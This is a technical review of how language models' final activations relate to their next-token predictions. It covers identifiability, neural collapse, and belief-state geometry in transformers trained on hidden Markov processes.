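A context's final activation after normalisation is a vector h of d numbers. Multiplying h by the unembedding matrix W gives the logits u = Wh, one for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Softmax then gives token i the probability p(i) = exp(u(i)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(u(j)) over the vocabulary, so u(i) = ln p(i) + ln Z.

If two contexts have the same probabilities, subtracting one set of logits from the other cancels ln p(i) and leaves the same number for every token:

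W(h₁ − h₂) = (c, c, …, c), with c = ln Z₁ − ln Z₂.

Suppose no vector multiplied by W gives the same non-zero number for every token. Then c = 0. If W also has full column rank, it maps only the zero vector to zero, so h₁ = h₂.

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) combine both requirements on W into the single condition that the differences between unembedding rows span all d dimensions. They expect language models to meet this condition easily, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The result applies to vectors after normalisation, so activations before normalisation can still differ in length.

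But exact equality almost never occurs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last token, even after training. By the argument above, they also almost never produce exactly the same probabilities. According to earlier work that Picozzi cites, much of a prompt can be reconstructed from its next-token distribution alone. Small differences in probability evidently carry a lot of information about the text so far, including its topic.

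### Nearly equal predictions

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "the", "scalpel" and "shareholder", and W is the identity matrix, so the three coordinates of h are the three logits. Contexts A and C are about a surgical operation, and context B is about a merger.

| Context | Vector | P("the") | P("scalpel") | P("shareholder") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (operation) | (10, 2, −6) | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 |
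| B (merger) | (10, −6, 2) | 0.9997 | 0.0000001 | 0.0003 |
| C (operation) | (2, 10, −6) | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 0.0000001 |

A and B have almost the same prediction but different topics, while A and C have the same topic but different predictions. The KL divergence from A to B is about 0.003 nats, and from A to C it is about 8. Yet A is exactly as far from B as from C, at a Euclidean distance of 11.3 and a cosine of 0.54. (The identity matrix does allow a shift of all logits at once, but each vector sums to 6, so no such shift separates them.)

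The order of the two improbable tokens still reflects the topic. Swapping them produces almost no KL divergence, but it moves the vector as far as swapping the two leading tokens does. Doubling all the vectors increases the distance between A and B to 22.6 but reduces their divergence to about 0.000002 nats. So the softmax does not force the vectors for two contexts to be close, even when the model gives "the" nearly all the probability after both.

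A formula in Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, makes the difference between the two measures explicit. Let F(h) = ln Z, and let ∇F(h) be the average of the unembedding rows, weighted by the probabilities after h. Then

KL(p_x ‖ p_y) = F(y) − F(x) − ∇F(x) · (y − x).

F is the same for A, B and C, so only the last term matters. That term weights each logit change by the token's probability in the first context. From A to B, the changes of −8 and +8 affect tokens with almost no probability. From A to C, a change of −8 affects a token with probability 0.9997. Euclidean distance counts these changes equally. Park and colleagues conclude that KL divergence provides the natural geometry for final vectors. Their argument concerns what researchers should measure and does not establish how training arranges the vectors.

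Because logits are linear in h, averaging two final vectors averages their logits, which favours tokens that both contexts allow. When Park and colleagues moved gradually from a context that led to "Paris" to one that led to "Berlin", both city names lost probability near the midpoint to words such as "the" and "called". Applying the unembedding to a cluster's average vector may therefore yield common function words even if each member strongly predicts something more specific.

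Close vectors do guarantee close predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that the squared distance between two sets of logits, after subtracting each set's mean, is at least twice the KL divergence. They state this for two models given the same input, but it holds equally for two contexts in one model, since the proof needs only two sets of logits over the same tokens. If s is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, then

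KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) ≤ ½ s² ‖h₁ − h₂‖².

Their bound in the opposite direction is very weak. It holds only if every token has probability at least τ, and it grows roughly in proportion to 1/τ. For A and B, it allows a squared distance of up to 24 million, while the actual value is 128. The 2026 paper also shows that using Jensen-Shannon divergence instead does not improve the dependence on τ.

For small changes there is a more exact relation, which also covers earlier layers. If δ is a small change to an activation h, then

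KL(p_h ‖ p_{h+δ}) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ.

At the last layer, G is the covariance of the unembedding rows under the model's probabilities. At an earlier layer, G also includes the effect of the layers in between. Picozzi tested the formula on 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The measured divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted one, with a median ratio of 1.000. The formula fails over longer distances. From A to C it gives 0.04 nats instead of 8, because the probabilities barely change near A and then change sharply where "scalpel" becomes more probable than "the". Neighbours in a collection of a thousand texts may well be too far apart for the formula to hold.

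### The choice of coordinates

At the last layer, Picozzi's change of coordinates replaces every h with Mh and W with WM⁻¹, where M is an invertible matrix, and leaves the logits unchanged. The table shows the effect of multiplying one coordinate of A, B and C by four and dividing the matching column of W by four.

| Coordinates | Cosine A, B | Cosine A, C | Distance A, B | Distance A, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
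| Original | 0.54 | 0.54 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| First stretched fourfold | 0.96 | 0.66 | 11.3 | 33.0 |
| Third stretched fourfold | −0.28 | 0.91 | 33.0 | 11.3 |

A's nearest neighbour is the context with the same prediction in the second row, as the continuation account requires, and the context with the same topic in the third, as the semantic account requires. All three versions make identical predictions. A transformer can make this change without new parts, because its final normalisation usually includes a learned multiplier for each coordinate. Cosines can therefore depend on whether a researcher records the vector before or after that multiplier.

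Identifiability theory concerns how much of a model's internals its outputs determine. If two models give the same probabilities for every input, and one meets the spanning condition for both its activations and its unembedding rows, then a single invertible matrix turns one model's final vectors into the other's. Linear maps preserve midpoints, so predictions determine whether one context's final vector lies exactly halfway between those of two others, but they do not determine lengths, angles or nearest neighbours.

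Nielsen and colleagues ask in the 2025 paper whether the theorem still holds when two models' predictions are close but not identical. They compare two models rather than two contexts in one model, so their results do not directly show which contexts are neighbours. They construct two models whose final vectors form one cluster per label, with the clusters in a different order in each. Lengthening the unembedding vectors makes both models more certain of the same labels, and the KL divergence between the models falls from 0.89 nats at a length of 3 to 0.0001 at 18. No linear map comes close to matching the two arrangements at any length. Their mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match, never exceeds 0.001. As with A and B, this happens because large differences among improbable labels have almost no effect on the divergence.

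Trained networks showed a milder version. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with a two-dimensional final layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One run placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and another between automobiles and horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a canonical correlation of 0.55. But the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1 nats, so their predictions were not close. This example shows that equally accurate models can differ internally, a weaker conclusion than the constructed pair supports.

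Another distance between models does guarantee similar vectors when it is small. It compares log-probabilities, so it remains sensitive to improbable tokens. The guarantee is informative only when this distance is below 1/(2d), where d is the number of dimensions, or about 0.0001 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for it to apply. In small synthetic tasks, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar vectors.

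Next-token training minimises a KL divergence, so it only weakly constrains the logits of improbable tokens. In the 2026 paper's experiments on a related case, student networks learned to imitate a teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved its linear structure better than students trained to minimise the KL divergence.

Activation distances seem to vary less between real language models than the algebra allows. Picozzi used representational similarity analysis to compare how ten models arrange the same texts. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for distances between next-token distributions and 0.61 for distances between last-layer activations. We would expect the second figure to be about as high as the first if predictions fixed activation distances, and much lower than 0.61 if the coordinates were arbitrary. Something in training must therefore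 favour certain coordinates, and neural collapse theory offers one explanation.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied classifiers that continue training after they have stopped making mistakes on the training data. They found four changes in the last layer:

- inputs with the same label converge on one vector, the mean for that label;
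- the means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two of C labels;
- each label's row in the output matrix lines up with its mean;
- the classifier ends up choosing the label whose mean is nearest.

With four labels the cosine is −1/3, and the means sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Neighbourhoods in such a network reflect only the label, so a photograph of a truck is as far from every automobile as from every horse.

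A simplified model, common in theoretical work, helps explain the first change. It ignores how a network computes its final vectors and optimises each vector directly, with a small penalty on length. For a fixed output matrix, the loss plus this penalty is strictly convex in each vector, so every input has exactly one best vector. That vector depends only on the input's label and frequency, so two equally frequent inputs with the same label receive the same vector.

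The penalty also largely determines the coordinates. Stretching the activations and shrinking the output matrix to match doesn't change the predictions, but it does change the total penalty. The solutions with the lowest penalty differ only by rotations, which preserve all distances and cosines. But developers usually penalise a transformer's weights rather than its activations, so this result only roughly describes real training.

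According to *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024), classical collapse requires a small number of equally common, unambiguous labels and training until the loss is close to zero. There can be at most d + 1 labels, because no more than d + 1 points can be equally far apart in d dimensions. Language modelling meets none of these conditions, because vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens of very unequal frequency, the same context can precede different tokens, and developers usually stop training after a few passes through the data.

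Ten labels cannot all be equally far apart in two dimensions. In the two-dimensional representations of Nielsen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, "truck" and "automobile" were neighbours in run after run. This is a hint that when some labels have to be close together, they may be the ones that are easy to confuse.

### When several tokens can follow

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, extend the theory to contexts with more than one possible next token. They list the distinct contexts in a training corpus and record how often each token z follows context j. With π_j for the frequency of the context and p_j(z) for the share of cases in which z follows, they minimise

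−Σ π_j Σ p_j(z) ln softmax_z(Wh_j) + (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²),

where H contains all the context vectors h_j and training may choose them freely. They then let the penalty λ shrink towards zero, as a stand-in for very long training.

The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the next-token frequencies in the corpus. To reach it, the model would have to assign zero probability to every token that never follows a given context. A softmax can only approach zero, by pushing the logits ever further apart. The vectors therefore grow without limit, and their directions come to depend only on which tokens can follow each context. A part of the logits that stays finite still encodes the exact frequencies.

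As a result, the vectors of two contexts with the same set of possible next tokens end up pointing in the same direction, even if the tokens' probabilities differ. Suppose "done" follows one context 90% of the time and "complete" 10%, and the other context has these figures reversed. The KL divergence between them is 1.76 nats, but in the limit their cosine is 1. By contrast, A and B have nearly matching predictions, but their vectors point 57 degrees apart. So even in this idealised setting, distance does not simply follow KL divergence.

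Computing the exact geometry is expensive for a large corpus, so Zhao and colleagues propose an approximation. If S_j is the set of tokens that can follow context j, and |S_j| is its size, then the dot product of two context vectors is roughly proportional to

|S_j ∩ S_k| − |S_j| |S_k| / V.

With a vocabulary of 104 and three possible tokens after each context, the predicted cosine is 1 for contexts that share all three tokens, 0.66 for two, 0.31 for one and −0.03 for none. If every context has one possible next token, the formula gives 1 for contexts with the same token and −1/(V − 1) for contexts with different ones, as in neural collapse. The formula gives common words the same weight as rare ones, so sharing "the" counts as much as sharing "scalpel".

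The main test used a small transformer with 4 layers and 128 dimensions. Zhao and colleagues selected about 400 frequent five-word contexts, with a vocabulary of 104 words, from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained the model until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its lower bound. The cosines between contexts closely matched both the exact theory and the approximation. In a 12-layer model trained on 100 stories, with about 100,000 contexts, those with the same next tokens also aligned closely, and those with none in common had low cosines, as predicted.

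These tests confirm the predicted geometry, but they don't establish whether it reflects shared continuations or similar meaning. For example, "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" aligned closely. Similar words can follow both, but both also introduce a child by name. A better test would include contexts on unrelated subjects with the same possible next words. The models also suited the theory unusually well, because they had more dimensions than tokens and were trained almost to the lowest possible loss, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge large models do not reach.

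Zhao and Thrampoulidis use the same theory to explain how categories of meaning could arise from next tokens alone. They start with a table that has a row for each token, a column for each context, and a 1 wherever the token can follow the context. They centre each column, then use singular value decomposition to split the table into independent patterns ranked by strength. For their sentences about organisms, the strongest pattern separates animals from plants, and the next mainly separates mammals from other animals. The theory predicts that word and context vectors line up with these patterns.

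Stronger patterns should also appear earlier in training. For a simplified loss based on squared errors, the time a pattern takes to appear is inversely proportional to its strength. A two-layer transformer trained with the usual loss also learned stronger patterns first. It could tell animals from plants by epoch 20, but learned narrower categories such as "lives in water" only between epochs 40 and 200. So a neighbourhood could change from "animals" to "animals that live in water" during training, even though it depends on possible next words throughout.

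Individual patterns were hard to interpret on simplified versions of TinyStories and WikiText (a set of Wikipedia articles), but combinations of five to seven patterns gave recognisable groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months. Contexts like "want to" and "have to" matched a group of infinitives, and "was so" and "was very" matched a group of adjectives. Most groups were grammatical categories, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute to the small samples and simple contexts.

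They found richer groups in GPT-2, using 500,000 contexts of one to ten tokens. Building the table at that size would have taken too much computation, so they derived the patterns from GPT-2's own vectors. The result shows that GPT-2 has interpretable groups, but it cannot show that shared next tokens produced them.

Long contexts pose another problem for the theory, because most of them have only one recorded next token. A model that reached the minimum training loss would put every context that happened to precede "done" in one place and every context that preceded "complete" in another, however similar the texts were. A useful language model must stop well short of this point. *Structure Before Collapse* uses artificial languages to study the geometry before models reach it.

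### The first test on language models

Wu and Papyan looked for neural collapse in language models by training 230 transformers on TinyStories. The models had 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, 1 to 12 layers and 64 to 1,024 dimensions. They labelled each context with the token that followed it in the data, which gave 29,233 possible labels.

For each token, one study averaged the final vectors of all contexts that preceded it and measured how widely those contexts spread around their average, relative to the distances between averages. This relative spread fell sharply in larger models and with more training, and models with less of it predicted unseen text better. With scale, the models' predictions also agreed more often with a rule that picks the token whose average is nearest to the context's vector.

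Collapse could not be complete, because the same context can precede different tokens. More than half of the text sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows about three-quarters of the time, so the same vector belongs to the group for the comma and to the groups for other tokens. Also, 29,233 group averages cannot all be equally far apart in at most 1,024 dimensions. The averages spread more evenly over a sphere as models grew, but the cosines between them became more unequal, which suggests that some pairs of tokens remained unusually close. That fits a geometry in which tokens share contexts better than it fits classical collapse, although Wu and Papyan did not test this explanation.

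To separate the effect of geometry from that of size, they compared 21 copies of a two-layer model that differed only in the random order of their training data.

| Property | R² with validation loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the nearest-average rule | 0.49 | 0.0001 |
| Even spread over a sphere | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of averages with unembedding rows | 0.32 | 0.0063 |
| Small spread within a token's contexts | 0.19 | 0.0485 |

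The study ran seven such tests, and the usual correction for that many lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007. The result for spread within a token's contexts, the property that matters most for neighbourhoods, does not meet this threshold, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the trend across model sizes. The study also grouped contexts only by next token, so it does not show whether contexts with the same next token sit closer together than contexts on the same topic.

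### Tokens that follow the same contexts

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves roughly that two tokens have nearby unembedding rows if they occur in similar contexts. The result is about these rows, not the activations. In next-token prediction, a token's context is the text before it, so this is a one-sided version of the distributional hypothesis.

Let D be the distance between the rows of two tokens, and H the Hellinger distance between the distributions of their contexts, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Then

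√(1 − exp(−b²D²/8)) − r ≤ H ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²D²/8)) + r, with r = √(ε/p).

Here ε is the average KL divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the model's, p is the frequency of the rarer token, and b and B are constants that depend on how the context vectors vary. If the model predicts perfectly, r is zero, and two tokens have the same row exactly when they have the same distribution of contexts.

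The bounds are weak for rare tokens. For a token that makes up one in 10,000, r reaches 1 and the bounds allow any value of H unless ε is below 0.0001 nats. Even with perfect prediction, the exact result covers only tokens of equal frequency. Two synonyms might occur in exactly the same contexts, with one always three times as likely as the other. The softmax here has no separate term for overall frequency, so only different rows can produce that ratio, and Wang's condition on b rules such pairs out. The theorem holds in any coordinates, but b and B depend on which are used, and a badly stretched space can make the bounds uninformative.

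In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, the model was not given the group assignments. Across all 120 pairs of groups, the distance between the groups' rows had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the difference between their contexts.

If "done" and "finished" have nearly the same unembedding row, every final vector of moderate length gives them nearly the same logit. The model then can't easily learn to strongly predict "done" after one context and "finished" after another, so the choice between synonyms should have little effect on the distance between the contexts' activations.

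### Earlier layers

Most of these results concern the last layer or the unembedding rows. The inference from equal predictions to equal vectors relies on W being linear and losing no information. It fails earlier in the network, where many non-linear layers separate the activations from the logits and could turn very different activations into similar final vectors. According to Nielsen and colleagues' 2025 paper, identifiability for intermediate layers is an open problem. Picozzi's formula applies to those layers, but it only describes how a small change there affects the prediction.

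The assumption that vectors can be chosen freely is also less plausible for middle layers. A transformer computes every activation from the tokens with the same weights, so contexts with similar wording tend to have similar activations in the early layers, whatever follows them. Training has to separate these activations where the continuations differ, but the separation may happen only in the last few layers. Similarity of meaning could therefore affect the middle layers in ways that a theory of freely chosen vectors doesn't account for.

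Finally, the theory covers only the next token. Middle-layer activations also feed into predictions at later positions, so those layers may need different activations for two contexts that have the same next-token distribution but whose continuations diverge later. Researchers have tested this on artificial processes for which they can calculate the belief state, an ideal observer's probabilities for the hidden state that generates the text.

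## Small transformers trained on processes with known hidden states

To test whether a transformer distinguishes two contexts that differ only in their later continuations, researchers need the continuation distribution at every horizon. They can compute it for sequences generated by a small random process, and since 2024 several groups have trained transformers on such sequences. The tokens have no meaning, so these experiments can't decide between the semantic account and the continuation account. They do show how far ahead differences in continuation can lie and still affect activations.

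### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a process that is always in one of a set of states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. For each token x, the entry in row i and column j of a matrix T(x) is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j.

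A belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer, who knows all these matrices, assigns to the hidden states after reading a context. Written as a row vector η, it changes with each new token x by Bayes' rule:

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

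The probability of any continuation follows from the same matrices:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_L | context) = η T(x₁) T(x₂) … T(x_L) **1**.

The context enters this formula only through η, so two contexts with the same belief state have the same distribution over continuations of any length, whatever tokens they contain. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state by this property, as any function of the context that keeps all the information in the context about future tokens.

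Nearby belief states also have similar futures. The continuation distribution is an average of the hidden states' own continuation distributions, weighted by the belief state η. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from one hidden state to another therefore changes the probability of any continuation, however long, by at most 10 percentage points. Distant belief states can also have similar futures if the hidden states themselves have similar continuation distributions.

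### The same next token, a different future

The Zero-One-Random process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states, Zero, One and Random, are named after what the process emits next. The observer does not know where in the cycle the sequence starts, so they initially assign each state a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the first token is 0. The Zero state always emits 0 and the Random state does so half the time, so the odds are two to one that the process was in Zero and is now in One. If the next token is 1, the process must have been in One, so the observer knows it is now in Random.

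If the first token is 1, the process is then in Random with probability 2/3 and in Zero with probability 1/3. The probability that it is in Random and emits a 0 next is 1/3 (2/3 × 1/2), and the probability that it is in Zero and emits a 0 next is also 1/3. After "10", the process is therefore equally likely to be in Zero or One.

| Context | P(Zero), P(One), P(Random) | P(next token is 0) | Next two tokens |
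|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 00 (1/6), 01 (1/3), 10 (1/3), 11 (1/6) |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 | 01, 10, 11 (1/3 each) |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 00, 01, 10 (1/3 each) |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 00, 10 (1/2 each) |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 01 (1/2), 10 (1/4), 11 (1/4) |
| 11 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 10, 11 (1/2 each) |

Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* that the process can produce only these seven belief states, however long the context. For example, "010" and "11" both show that the process is in Zero, so they have identical futures although they end in different tokens.

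After either "01" or "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two next-token predictions is zero. Over two tokens, the divergence is 0.45 nats, about two-thirds of the maximum. The nearest neighbour of "10" depends on the prediction horizon. It is "01" (or the empty context) by next-token distribution, but "0" by Euclidean distance between belief states, with "0" at a distance of 0.24 and "01" at 1.22.

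### The Mess3 fractal

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether trained transformers arrange their activations in this way. Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, each with probability 0.05. It then emits the token matching its resulting state with probability 0.85, or one of the other two tokens, each with probability 0.075.

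After A, the belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first entry to 0.97, while a B changes the belief state to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The order of the tokens matters, because "BA" leads to (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). Three probabilities that sum to 1 define a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy near one corner, and the next token does the same to that copy. The belief states for all possible contexts therefore form a fractal.

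The transformer had four layers, 64 dimensions and a context of ten tokens, and it was trained only to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues ran every possible input through it and recorded the final-layer activation a at each position. They used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c for which Wa + c came closest to the true belief state. The points Wa + c reproduced the fractal in fine detail.

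To test whether the regression was flexible enough to produce the fractal from unrelated data, they randomly reassigned the belief states to different inputs and fitted it again. The new regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. The fractal was absent at the start of training and became sharper as the transformer's predictions improved.

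With much longer training, the match can stop improving. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) repeated the experiment with 16 random seeds and ten times as many steps. The regression error fell smoothly along with the prediction loss. But in one run of 100 million steps, the error eventually rose and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts notes that a finite transformer can't compute the ideal belief states exactly, and suggests that this model came close to the ideal arrangement before settling on a slightly different one.

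But experiments on Mess3 can't show whether a model arranges contexts by the next token alone or by longer continuations. If b is the probability that the process is in state A, the probability that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659b, and the same formula holds for B and C. The next-token distributions are therefore a copy of the belief states with every distance multiplied by 0.659. A model that arranged contexts purely by next-token distribution would produce the same fractal.

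### The decisive test

The second process, Random–Random–XOR (RRXOR), emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. For an observer who knows where each group of three begins, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. But after a first bit of 0 the next two bits are 00 or 11, and after a first bit of 1 they are 01 or 10. The two contexts therefore have the same next-token distribution but no two-token continuation in common.

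The process has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token distribution. Shai and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression and measured the distances between pairs of belief states as the transformer represented them. These distances matched those between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched those between the next-token distributions with an R² of only 0.31. The activations therefore contained differences between contexts that had no effect on the next token.

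The regression failed on each layer alone and succeeded only when Shai and colleagues concatenated the activations from all layers. They expected the last layer to fail because by then the model can discard whatever does not affect the next token. But the model doesn't have to discard that information here. Equal predictions imply equal final vectors only if the unembedding rows span every dimension, and the rows of two tokens can't span 64 dimensions.

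Shai and colleagues argue that the model keeps the information because it would otherwise predict later tokens less accurately. This has been proven for recurrent networks, which carry everything they retain in one vector. It is only a hypothesis for transformers, which can attend to earlier tokens and recompute the information when they need it. The model also doesn't have to represent the information linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without a linear representation of the belief states.

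### From a fitted projection to raw neighbourhoods

Shai and colleagues computed the R² of 0.95 from distances measured after fitting a projection from the activations to the belief states. If the activations encode the belief states linearly, such a projection will find them, and the projected distances will match those between belief states almost automatically. Distances between the raw activations could still be very different.

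Suppose an activation has two coordinates that encode the belief state, each between 0 and 1, and a third that is +5 at odd positions and −5 at even ones. A regression recovers the belief state perfectly by giving the third coordinate no weight. But the nearest neighbours of an activation at an odd position will all come from odd positions, however poorly their belief states match, as long as the collection contains enough odd-position activations.

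Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, prove that an invertible change of coordinates, like Picozzi's, can give a layer's activations almost any pattern of variance without changing how much an ordinary linear regression can recover from them. They saw a similar effect when they trained small transformers on HMM sequences, then trained them further with rewards that depended on only part of the hidden state. In 172 runs, the share of variance belonging to the unrewarded part fell to less than a tenth of its original value. In 153 of those runs, a regression could still recover that part at least 90% as well as before. Information that accounts for so little variance has little influence on which activations are neighbours.

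Methods that choose directions without using the belief states give better evidence about raw distances. One such method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the directions in which activations vary most, and these dominate Euclidean distance. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) applied PCA to one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 processes. The leading components of the final activations showed the belief-state fractal. Raw neighbourhoods in that layer therefore probably follow belief states, although in Mess3 this also means they follow next-token distributions.

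In the same transformers, activations formed a different fractal after attention but before the feedforward network. Attention can only add up separate contributions from earlier tokens, with less weight on more distant ones, but in an exact belief update the effect of one token depends on the others. The feedforward network turns the sum into something close to the exact belief state, so neighbourhoods can change within a single layer.

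Clustering tests raw distances more directly. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained two-layer transformers on four-state HMMs with six tokens. It then divided the activations into four clusters with k-means, which relies on Euclidean distance. If the clusters correspond to hidden states, transitions between them should follow the true transition probabilities. The table shows the KL divergence between the true probabilities and those recovered from the clusters, so lower is better.

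| How well tokens reveal the state | Trained model | Untrained model | Shuffled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Poorly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When tokens revealed the hidden state well, the clusters followed it, but those of an untrained network did so almost equally well, because even random weights preserve information about recent tokens. Training clearly helped only when tokens were moderately revealing. When tokens revealed little, the clusters matched the hidden states no better than shuffled ones did, although a linear regression still recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.78. A good linear fit therefore did not mean that raw clusters matched the hidden states. Some of this mismatch was unavoidable, since even an ideal observer would rarely have known the hidden state.

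In all three cases, the regressions were no better on activations from trained networks than on those from untrained ones, and a regression on the last four tokens did at least as well. So a high R² means little without these controls. Training has a larger effect for processes with longer memories. In an experiment by Ray and colleagues, the R² was 0.985 for a trained network and 0.45 for an untrained one.

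### Several hidden variables at once

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied how a transformer arranges its activations when several hidden variables together affect what comes next, as topic, grammatical structure and speaker do in a sentence. They ran five small processes side by side, three of them Mess3 processes. They assigned one of 432 tokens to each combination of outputs, and nothing in the data indicated that a token had five parts.

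For five processes with three hidden states each, a belief state over all combinations of hidden states varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. If the processes are independent, five separate belief states contain the same information in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. At the start of training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. By the end, 11 did, although the model had 120 available. The leading directions for different processes were nearly perpendicular.

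These measurements concern the variance of whole activations, so they bear directly on neighbourhoods. In perpendicular subspaces, squared distances add up:

d² = d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅².

Two contexts are then close only if their belief states are similar for all five processes. If language models do the same with topic and grammar, two contexts with the same topic could be far apart because they are at different points in a sentence. The variable with the most variance would also have the most influence on which contexts are neighbours.

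Transformers seem biased toward this arrangement even when it loses information. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, which made beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. The activations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They spread into more dimensions only later, and only when the noise was high enough for the extra dimensions to be useful. But each process's belief state corresponded to exactly one next-token distribution, as in Mess3, so this experiment doesn't distinguish short horizons from long ones either.

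Ray and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from two Mess3 processes that use the same three tokens but have different probabilities. Each sequence came entirely from one process, so an observer has to work out which process is producing it as well as that process's current state. The belief states vary in five dimensions and the next-token distributions in only two, so very different belief states can give nearly the same next-token distribution. A linear map recovered the five-dimensional belief states from the third of four layers alone. In RRXOR, belief states with information beyond the next token were spread over several layers, but this result shows that they don't always have to be.

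Ray and colleagues compare the choice of process to the different sources of a language model's training text. "Do not make" could begin a Reddit comment or a line in an instruction manual, which would continue differently. Genre and topic are hidden variables, like the choice of process. If activations follow belief states, texts on different topics will lie apart in activation space because their later continuations differ, even when the next word is the same.

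Ray and colleagues found a geometry in which each of the two processes has its own triangle of belief states, scaled by the probability that this process is the source. As one source becomes unlikely, its triangle shrinks and the distances within it become almost zero. They point out that a model could also store the source probabilities separately and keep both triangles at full size. The information and the number of dimensions would be the same, but the neighbours would be different. They also found that the scaled geometry appeared most cleanly when the network started with small weights.

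### Towards natural text

Pretrained language models can learn an unfamiliar HMM from a long sample in the prompt. Li and colleagues cite work by Balcells and colleagues (2026) in which open models built up belief states this way, including components that do not affect the next token. When Li and colleagues tested three pairs of Qwen models, linear regression recovered these components both before and after post-training.

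Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) give reasons for caution in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. In Qwen3-1.7B, a regression on the 243 leading principal components of the activations recovered the belief states of a three-state HMM almost perfectly from the first layer onwards. With only nine components, it worked well in the earliest and latest layers but not in between, so the directions that dominate raw distance in the middle layers evidently reflected mostly other things. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the ideal update with statistics over a short window of recent tokens. They found the same in a one-layer transformer trained on a single HMM, where the transformer's output weights closely matched those of a predictor that uses only the last eight tokens. If the models do rely on recent tokens in this way, contexts that share those tokens may be neighbours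 even when older tokens give them different belief states.

Researchers have no list of hidden states for ordinary text, so they cannot fit a regression to them. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) instead looked for triangles and similar shapes in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Levinson grouped 16,384 of these directions into clusters and searched for clusters whose contributions to the activations filled a triangle or tetrahedron. Thirteen clusters looked promising, and in one of them the three corners roughly corresponded to writing in the first, second and third person.

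Several unrelated directions can also fill a triangle if each covers one part of it. Levinson's main test was therefore whether a context's position in the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than any single direction in the cluster. Of the 13 clusters, three passed for contexts near the corners and four for contexts in the interior. Two of these passed both versions, so five passed at least one. None of the three comparison clusters, which were built from random groups of directions, passed either version.

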